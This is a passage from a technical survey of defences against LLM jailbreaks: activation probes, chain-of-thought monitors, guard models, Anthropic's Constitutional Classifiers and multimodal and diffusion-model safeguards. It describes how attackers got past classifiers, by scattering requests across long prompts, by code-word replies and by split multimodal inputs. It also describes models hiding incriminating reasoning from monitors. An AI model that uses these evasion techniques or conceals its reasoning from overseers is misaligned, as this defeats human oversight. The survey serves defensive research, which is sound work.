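Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and σ turns a logit into a probability. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual penalty for a wrong probability p, and equals −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

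For a simple example, take an exchange with only two positions. The smoothed logit is −4 at the opening and +3 later on.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | 1.53 | 3.05 |

If the exchange is harmful, both verdicts are correct, since the harm appears only in the second part. Equal weights still produce a large loss, nearly all of it from the opening. Softmax weights count the later position about 1,100 times as much as the opening, so the loss almost disappears. If the whole exchange is harmless, the +3 is a false alarm, and softmax weights double the penalty for it. The larger penalty suits a streaming check, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of a harmless answer.

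### Cost and results

The probe needs very little computation because the main model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

They tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which paid testers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included none of these testers' work. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the all-layer probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the smaller of two outside classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Using fewer layers made the probe worse, as did removing either the smoothing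 or the softmax weighting. SIREN, a guard model that Jiao and colleagues present in *LLM Safety From Within*, also uses features from many layers.

The 1.4% attack success rate is encouraging for such a simple classifier, but the test used recorded attacks that were not adapted to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared, which they say may understate the success rate. Anthropic's production system supplements the probe by passing suspicious exchanges to an outside classifier.

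### Where probes fall short

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They checked only the prompt, and some of their test prompts hid a short request among nearly a million tokens of code. A linear probe that averages its scores over such a prompt dilutes the evidence until it disappears. One alternative averages over windows of ten tokens, gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and uses the highest result. The table compares both with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier:

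| Test | Averaging linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New narrative disguises missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The windowed probe fixed the problem with long prompts without training on long examples, which cost 22 times as much. It also compares well with a full language model that costs over 10,000 times as much to run. But it missed more than two-fifths of the new disguises, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has nevertheless put probes informed by this work into public versions of Gemini.

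They also tried an earlier Anthropic method, which trains a linear probe on averages and uses the highest running average as the score. It caught 98% of attacks in long prompts but flagged 75% of harmless conversations written to resemble gradual attacks. That probe lacked the softmax-weighted loss, so the result is weak evidence of how the newer one would perform, but it does suggest that averaging over a window is not enough by itself to prevent false alarms.

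Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the outside classifiers did. Setting the threshold on WildChat would not reveal this problem, because its conversations are mostly everyday ones.

A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which the bank lacks. Each model needs its own probe, because the same activation can mean different things in different models. Even fine-tuning can shift the relevant directions, and Chua and colleagues had to recalculate theirs repeatedly during training. Attackers can also manipulate activations as well as text, so a probe may miss an attack optimised to keep the probe's score low.

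### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and stop the model before the answer begins. A request disguised in the prompt may appear in plain language in the reasoning. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment example, the model decoded a coded request in its reasoning, where a monitor could have read it even if the model had complied. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI recommend in their *AI Security Leaderboard* report (2026) screening reasoning as well as inputs and outputs, so that one check can catch what another misses.

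Unlike a probe's score, written reasoning also gives a reviewer something to read. But it is useful only under certain conditions, which Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. The reasoning is in language that people can read.
3. It reflects the computation that produces the answer.
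4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour in it.
5. Reading it improves detection compared with watching only the model's actions.

The third condition is hard to verify because it can fail in several ways and no single test covers them all. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Testers can look for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The written reasoning may also play no part in producing the answer, in which case editing it may not affect the answer as expected. Or the model may encode information in its exact wording, so that paraphrasing the reasoning makes the model perform worse.

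Evidence from 2025 on monitoring a model's chain of thought was fairly positive. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems, but the test measured ordinary behaviour and did not include models trying to evade a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described such monitoring as a "fragile opportunity" that new training methods or model designs could weaken.

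Newer models' reasoning has begun to get harder to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning. Astra was better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, an ability it would probably need to hide its intentions from a monitor. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models. A monitor that worked well on one model may therefore miss more on its successor.

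Most of this evidence concerns AI agents that misbehave on their own, whereas in a jailbreak the harmful intention belongs to the user, and the model may sincerely accept a false pretext. Its reasoning can then be an accurate record of why it complied and still describe the request as fiction or authorised research. Davies and Bearman warn that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model is not trying to deceive. A monitor for jailbreaks should therefore judge what the model is about to provide rather than rely on the model's opinion of the request.

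Developers also have to be careful about using the monitor's results in training, because penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to leave out the incriminating text while behaving as before. The monitor would then flag fewer problems and be less reliable.

The bank may not be able to use this method either, because developers have reasons to withhold raw reasoning. Competitors could train models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous details that the final answer omits. A company that does have access can measure how much the reasoning helps by running two monitors on the same jailbreaks and harmless requests, one given the reasoning and one given only the prompt and answer.

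## Checking the output with classifiers and language models

The bank may not have access to the hosted model's activations or raw reasoning, but it can always read an answer before passing it on. An answer is often easier to judge than the prompt, because the model has already interpreted any disguised request. The checker can be a general language model instructed to judge the answer, a second call to the main model, or a guard model trained for the task.

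### General models as judges

A general model needs no labelled examples. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, it applies a written policy that the operator can change without retraining the model. The results can depend heavily on the policy's wording, as Fomin found with prompts.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, compared general models with trained guards on about 7,800 answers from five public collections. They report the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) with recall R (the share of harmful answers caught):

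$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Checker | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 77% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | General | 74% |
| GPT-4o | General | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 63% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Guard | 81% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 78% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 65% |
| Llama Guard 7B | Guard | 58% |

A guard that catches 90% of harmful answers with 70% of its flags correct has an F1 of 79%, and so does one with those two figures swapped. An operator therefore can't tell from F1 alone whether to expect more missed harmful answers or more false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would also be much lower in live use, where harmful answers are rare.

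The general models' scores partly reflect refusals to judge the material because it was harmful. The models refused between 25% and 46% of the requests, averaged over this and two related tasks, and Liu and colleagues counted those refusals as verdicts of "harmful". An operator could do the same, but would then block some harmless answers on sensitive subjects. Anthropic had a milder form of this problem in a public test in February 2025, when the copy of Claude that graded the entries refused to grade about 1% of them, and 10% on one question. All the general models in the table date from 2024, and newer ones may well be better judges.

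Having a model review its own answers is the easiest option to set up, because the operator already has the model. The review can also leave out the conversation that led the model to comply. However, a model that failed to recognise a harmful request may fail to recognise the harmful answer for the same reason, and running a large model a second time to check every answer is expensive.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who developed the first Constitutional Classifiers, came closest to testing self-review. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check prompts sent to the same model and its answers, using plain instructions, reasoning before the verdict, or 32 worked examples. Classifiers fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more jailbreaks than any of these prompted checks, refused less real traffic and used less compute. The comparison shows the value of training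 a classifier, but not whether a model is at a disadvantage when judging its own answers, because it didn't include an equally capable outside model.

### Trained guard models

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Liu and colleagues first trained it on about 127,000 labelled examples with explanations written by GPT-4o. They then trained it further on examples where its repeated attempts gave different verdicts, giving more weight to those it usually got wrong.

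Reasoning helps less in checking answers than one would expect from the headline scores. An 8-billion-parameter guard trained on the same collections without reasoning scored 79.8%, against 81.0% for the full method in the same comparison. The version without reasoning took 14 milliseconds per query on an H100, a data-centre chip, and wrote 17 tokens, compared with 36 milliseconds and 260 tokens for the full method. Reasoning added 1.8 points to the smallest model's score. It added 14 points to the middle-sized model's score, mostly because that model's version without reasoning had done unusually badly.

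Later work supports the same conclusion. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a 2-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a label and averaged 77.3% on answers, compared with 76.6% for a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons first. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes another classifier without written reasoning, which scored 82.7%, compared with 82.4% for WildGuard and 84.1% for a much larger guard. It had up to 16.6 times less delay than guards built on language models. These averages come from different collections, so they are comparable only within each paper.

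Differences of a point or two mean little, because the benchmark labels contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues showed three people GuardReasoner's explanations and asked them to relabel the cases it had apparently got wrong. On harmful prompts, the corrected labels raised its score from 81% to 90%, and GPT-4o's from 78% to 81%. This procedure favours GuardReasoner, since nobody rechecked the labels it agreed with, but the results suggest that a good part of the remaining error comes from mistakes in the benchmarks.

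Language makes a bigger difference. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives WildGuard an F1 of 74.5% on harmful answers in English and 44.4% in Arabic. The team's own 8-billion-parameter guard, trained on many languages, scored about 78% in English and 77% in Arabic. An English test of the bank's guard is not much use if its assistant answers in Arabic.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured a delay of 50 to 90 milliseconds for guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card. A probe that reuses the main model's activations added about 4 milliseconds. A customer would hardly notice 90 milliseconds after a complete answer, but the delay matters if the guard has to run repeatedly while the model generates the answer.

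### Fitting a guard to a policy

A trained guard has learnt someone else's policy, which the operator may disagree with. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's first guard, found that examples in the guard's prompt could adapt it to a different policy. Further fine-tuning also worked and needed less data than training a new guard from scratch.

Qwen3Guard offers a cruder adjustment, a third label called "controversial" that the operator can treat as either "safe" or "unsafe". To create this label, the Qwen team split its training data in half and trained a stricter and a looser guard on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team marked an example "controversial" where the two guards disagreed.

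The team's published averages use whichever setting did better on each benchmark, which an operator can't know in advance for its own traffic. With the strict setting throughout, the 8-billion-parameter guard's average would fall only from 83.9% to 83.6% for answers, but from 90.0% to 86.2% for prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests this is because some benchmarks allow a borderline prompt in the expectation that the model will answer it safely, while others require it to be stopped at once. There is less room for disagreement once the answer exists, which is a practical argument for checking answers.

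### Judging an unfinished answer

Most chat services show the answer as the model writes it. The guard must then either judge text that is incomplete or make the user wait. *SentGuard* (2026) treats this as a choice of when to call the guard. Suppose an answer has 600 tokens in 30 sentences, and each check has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm:

| When the guard runs | Checks | Chance of a false alarm |
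|---|---|---|
| After every token | 600 | 5.8% |
| After every sentence | 30 | 0.3% |
| After the whole answer | 1 | 0.01% |

Scores on neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the real differences would be smaller, but a guard that runs often still needs a very low error rate per check. *SentGuard* takes a middle course by checking one sentence while the main model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. This hides most of the delay, but if harm emerges only over several sentences, the user may still see part of it.

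A streaming guard has to be tested on answers as they unfold, because its score on complete answers would be a poor measure of how it behaves in a live chat. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) feeds answers to its guard one token at a time and counts an answer as flagged if the guard would have stopped it at any point.

Sharma and colleagues check every token. Their output classifier is a language model with an extra output that estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. It stores its earlier computations, so each new token adds only a little work. The training loss combines ordinary next-token prediction, which keeps the model stable, with a penalty at every position:

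$$L=\lambda L_{\text{next token}}+\sum_{t}\mathrm{BCE}(y,p_t),\qquad p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s)$$

Here y is the label of the complete answer, z the classifier's logit at a position, and λ the weight on next-token prediction. BCE and σ have the same meaning as in the probe's loss. The maximum is the highest score so far, so after scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 it is still 0.7. This matches live use, because a service can't undo its decision to stop an answer. Training on the maximum alone was unstable, since only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with ω at 0 and raised it gradually to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. When Cunningham and colleagues later tried this loss on a probe, their own softmax-weighted version did better.

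A streaming classifier can block an answer after harmful text has already been shown. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each answer that only the output classifier had caught at the point where the classifier would have stopped it, then used a language model to check whether the remaining text was already harmful. The text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the 10,000. Counting these as failures, along with the answers that the system never blocked, raises the failure rate from 3.3% to at most about 4.5%.

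A classifier's effectiveness also depends on the software around it. During one test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one participant appear to have found a universal jailbreak.

### How Constitutional Classifiers are made

General-purpose guards cover many kinds of harm fairly shallowly. Sharma and colleagues wanted classifiers for one narrow and very dangerous area, where few real examples exist to train on. They generated the examples from written rules:

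1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining and producing restricted chemicals, and the harmless one includes school chemistry and common medicines.
2. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, and then answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
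4. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including very long prompts and attacks over several turns.
5. The developers fine-tune an input classifier and an output classifier on all this, together with ordinary harmless requests written by contractors.
6. They choose the pair of thresholds that catches the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns.

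The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one because, without it, a classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious, and the developers would have to set the threshold so high that more attacks got through. When someone finds a weakness, the developers can add a category or a new kind of variation and generate more examples. This takes longer than editing a general judge's instructions, because they also have to retrain the classifiers, but it produces a smaller model that does one job well. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation all generally improved detection.

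### Results of the first system

Anthropic first tested a prototype in which classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded that same model. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to draw out answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which met the standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant obtained six across all of their reports.

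The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so nobody could have run it as a service. The result shows that classifiers can stop determined attackers when false alarms hardly matter.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a tenth of the testers' queries through different versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with ordinary safety training did so for 14%. The 16% rate was low because many testers had altered the questions until they were no longer quite equivalent to the originals. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

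The use of "universal" as the standard rests on an argument about what an attacker needs. A weapon takes many steps, and a beginner who gets one of them wrong fails. Sharma and colleagues assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They also assume, from their best tester's results, that an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. For N steps, the attacker's chance relative to someone with an unguarded model is then

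$$\left(\frac{0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5}{0.95}\right)^{N}=\left(\frac{0.77}{0.95}\right)^{N}$$

With 50 steps, this comes to about 1 in 36,000, and Sharma and colleagues' simulation gave a median of about 1 in 100,000. Neither number is a forecast, because real attackers can ask follow-up questions and repeat a failed step, which the formula leaves out. But the formula explains why the researchers worry much more about a jailbreak that works every time than about an occasional harmful answer.

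The second version was meant for real use. Its classifiers, made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with 10,000 synthetic prompts. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

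The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Nearly all of this came from reading prompts, so checking only the output would have added very little. In a sample of real traffic, the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, which means the input made up 97% of the text to check.

The output classifier also did better on jailbreaks that used techniques absent from its training than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. A new technique changes the prompt, but the resulting answer may look much like other harmful answers. Some of these jailbreaks also made the model write worse answers, which were probably easier to flag.

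From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to break a public demonstration. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

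Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have repaired a live system. The result is still a useful correction to the earlier one, because a system with a tolerable rate of false alarms held out for days against a motivated crowd before it failed.

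### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Several of the successful methods exploited the fact that neither classifier read the prompt and the reply together. An attacker could get past both by scattering the request through a long prompt and having the model reply in code words. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code, but Cunningham and colleagues found ways around this in further testing.

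Such disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggested that an attacker could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

Their remedy, the exchange classifier, replaces the input classifier and reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. Code words are easier to spot next to the text that defines them, and a scattered request often becomes visible when the model starts to put it back together. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because an ordinary input classifier worked well when given both sides of the conversation.

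The bank can use the same idea without Anthropic's software. GuardReasoner and Qwen3Guard accept the prompt along with the answer, so in this respect they already work as exchange classifiers. If the bank sends its guard only the answer, perhaps to save compute, it loses the protection of having the two checked together.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the exchange classifier with a rebuilt version of the older pair. They gave paid testers eight questions and counted a "high-risk" finding when one attack obtained answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers made 13 such findings against the older pair in 695,000 queries and 2 against the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 attacks on the older pair obtained answers to all eight questions, and by the testers' account these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the 2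 attacks on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours. The exchange classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so some of the improvement may have come from its size. It also cost 50% more to run than the older pair.

### The two-stage and production systems

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the main one, which makes the final decision. A false alarm by the smaller classifier uses some extra compute but does not lead to a refusal, so the first-stage threshold can be low enough to catch nearly every attack.

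The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one. If the large one costs 1 unit per exchange, the two stages together cost about

$$0.33+0.10\times 1=0.43$$

units, 77% of which goes to the first stage. The complete system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier. But the new version of the large classifier was already about three times cheaper by itself, thanks to a newer base model and more efficient software. The two-stage design therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

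The first stage was now the main expense, and the production system replaces it with the linear probe. The probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score combines both logits:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, for example, the result is −0.25, so a strong sign of safety from the classifier can outweigh a mild sign of harm from the probe. Combining the two worked better than combining two outside classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, presumably because one works from activations and the other from text. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for these comparisons on the same attacks they used for testing, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights did almost as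 well.

The table gives compute relative to the older pair of classifiers. The intervals, calculated here from the counts, are approximate 95% Poisson intervals.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
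| Two-stage | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and well supported. A figure of 3.5 means 3.5% of the compute used by the older classifiers, not of the compute used by the main model. Anthropic says the classifiers add roughly 1% to the main model's compute for Claude Opus 4.

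The flag rates are harder to compare. Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but this is measured against the 0.38% reported in 2025 for a different system with different rules and thresholds. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% of the older pair in the table, and the two intermediate systems flagged less than the production system does. The production figure also comes from a trial alongside the live service, while the other three rates come from the first week of deployment. All four are low enough that most users would never notice the flagging.

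### How far the ranking can be trusted

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four. The counts are too small to establish that. If findings occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing k of them when the expected number is μ is

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{k}}{k!}$$

and a 95% interval contains the rates that fit reasonably well with the observed count. A single finding fits a very wide range. The intervals for the first and last systems overlap for most of their length. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two systems are equal, but a direct comparison is no more decisive. These two systems had 14 findings between them, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally hard to break, it would still have had one finding or none about 15% of the time.

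The three newer systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, less than half the older pair's rate. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large in the newer systems' favour would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading the prompt and the answer together helps, but there is almost no evidence about which of the three newer designs is hardest to break. Even this somewhat overstates the evidence, because one persistent tester can send thousands of related queries, which are not independent trials.

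The tests also differed systematically. The two older systems guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange and two-stage systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model matters little, since their earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000 while paying less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The better information and bigger reward should have produced more findings, but the lower pay for partial success may have produced fewer, because an attack that answered six of the eight questions still counted as high-risk but earned less.

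Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but a footnote reports that expert testers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but the two-stage system had looked equally secure until a different group attacked it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that well-resourced attackers have since got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers with almost no loss in the model's abilities.

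## Defending image, audio and video models

A bank customer may want to send the assistant a voice message or a photograph of a letter, and other services create pictures and video. When a model takes in images or sound and answers in text, a text guard can check the answer but may miss a harmful request in the image or recording. Models that generate images, sound or video often take a text prompt, but a text guard can't judge what they produce. Some systems both take in and generate these media. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into GPT-4o that can take in a picture and transform it.

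### Why safety training in text does not carry over

According to a survey of multimodal jailbreaks by Liu and colleagues, a model that reads images and answers in text typically has an encoder that turns the image into numbers, an interface that converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and a language model that writes the answer. Mismatched generalisation can occur here too, because the language model may have learned to refuse a written request, but a picture of the same request reaches it as different numbers, which its safety training may never have covered.

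A prompt may also be harmful only when its text and image are combined. If a user attaches a picture of a bomb and asks "How do I make this?", a filter that checks only the text will find nothing harmful.

Developers can extend refusal training to examples that pair a picture and a request with a suitable answer. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists public collections that range from about 3,000 to 100,000 examples. The largest, SPA-VL, contains only harmful requests, so a developer who used it would have to add harmless ones from elsewhere. Otherwise the model could learn to refuse harmless requests that come with pictures, as GPT-4o often did.

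### Converting and cleaning the input

The simplest input check extracts text from the input and runs an ordinary text guard on it. Text recognition extracts the words in an image, and transcription converts speech to text. This works for a photo of a written request, but it misses drawings and background sounds. Another model can describe the image, and *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) uses such descriptions to include text-only guards in its comparison. However, a short description may leave out the detail that makes the request harmful.

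Text recognition also doesn't help when an attacker changes the pixels very slightly so that the encoder misreads the image. Purification is meant to destroy these changes before the image reaches the encoder. The software may blur, compress or resize the picture, or add random noise and use a generative model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. Like SmoothLLM, this relies on the attack being more fragile than the content. Stronger purification removes more of the attack but also more of the picture, and the small print on a photographed bank statement would be among the first details lost. Purification doesn't stop a harmful request written in large, clear letters. An attacker who knows which purifier the operator uses can also look for changes that survive it.

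There is less research on audio. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, found a lack of defences aimed specifically at audio-visual jailbreaks.

### Multimodal guard models

A multimodal guard avoids the conversion to text by reading the picture and the words together. *OmniGuard* (2025) extends this to video and audio, and gives a label, a category of harm and an explanation. *ProGuard* (2025), which presents another such guard, notes that the categories and training data of earlier ones remain skewed towards text. The scores fit that description. Wang and colleagues tested guards on seven tasks with images and four with text alone, and measured these average F1 scores:

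| Guard | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| ProGuard 7B | 74.1% | 79.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 73.6% | 80.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 4B | 69.8% | 79.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision 11B | 28.7% | 71.7% |

The image tasks may be harder, but that would not explain why Meta's two Llama Guards fall so much further than the rest. SafeAtlas Guard is the researchers' own model, and its lead is probably somewhat inflated because they set its threshold separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's validation examples where these existed. They could do this because the model produces a continuous risk score. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can't be tuned this way.

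In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with 11,024 harmful requests to video generators, each combining two or more of text, image, audio and video. The table shows the share of these requests that each of three guards flagged, and the last row gives their false positive rates on 550 harmless requests. Qwen3-Omni is a general-purpose model, and PerceptGuard is the researchers' own guard.

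| Kind of request | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 73.8% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Disguised | 39.3% | 51.0% | 83.1% |
| Optimised text or altered speech | 52.3% | 50.0% | 94.9% |
| Split into a sequence of fragments | 48.8% | 52.1% | 91.7% |
| Harmless | 10.2% | 24.0% | 8.6% |

Harmless inputs also made harmful ones harder to detect. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 88% of direct requests in which all four inputs were harmful, but 56% of those in which only one was.

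PerceptGuard's training addresses this by comparing the risk score of the whole request, r_J, with the scores of its separate inputs, r_i. If the inputs are harmless alone but harmful together, the training adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\;0.2+\max_i r_i-r_J\big)$$

For example, if the text scores 0.1 and the image 0.2, the combination must score at least 0.4 to avoid a penalty. A second penalty applies when harmless inputs pull the combined score well below the one harmful input's score, and a third when harmless inputs score much higher together than apart. Adding these penalties raised the share of harmful requests caught from 71.4% to 76.2%. Training the guard to write explanations and name the type of attack raised it to 86.1%.

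PerceptGuard's training data covers the same four types of attack as the benchmark, so the guard would probably do worse on a new type. Its false positive rate is also far higher than that of Anthropic's first deployable text classifiers, although the two rates come from very different samples of harmless requests. A guard like this seems better suited to selecting requests for a second check than to blocking them outright.

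### Guiding a diffusion model away from unwanted content

Most of the published defences inside image generators were designed for diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released with public weights in 2022. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. The generator starts from random noise and, at each step, predicts which part of the current image is noise so that the software can remove some of it. Layers called cross-attention let the embeddings influence this prediction. To strengthen the influence of the prompt, the software makes two predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

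$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,t)+\alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon(x_t,t)]$$

Here x is the partly denoised image at step t, c is the prompt, ε is the predicted noise, and α, often about 7.5, sets how closely the image follows the prompt.

An operator can screen the prompt with an ordinary text filter or check its embeddings. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a tool called GuardT2I that checks the embeddings. The generator responds to the embeddings, so an odd spelling that gets past a word list may still be recognisable there.

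At each step of generation, safety guidance makes an extra prediction for an unwanted concept, such as nudity, and pushes the image away from it. Safe Latent Diffusion is the best-known method of this kind. A single direction may not cover a concept as varied as violence, so *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses several reference points for each concept. *SteerDiff* (2024) reports that 25% of attacks aimed at producing nudity still succeeded despite steering, the lowest rate in its comparison.

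Guidance leaves the weights unchanged, so a service can adjust it or add a concept without retraining. For the same reason, anyone who downloads the model can switch the guidance off.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure edits the weights so that the model no longer draws a given subject. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, developed a widely used method called ESD. It aims for a new model whose probability of producing an image x is

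$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The more clearly an image shows the concept c, the less likely the new model should be to produce it, and η sets the strength of this effect. A diffusion model never computes these probabilities directly, but its noise predictions correspond to their gradients. The formula therefore translates into a target for the predicted noise:

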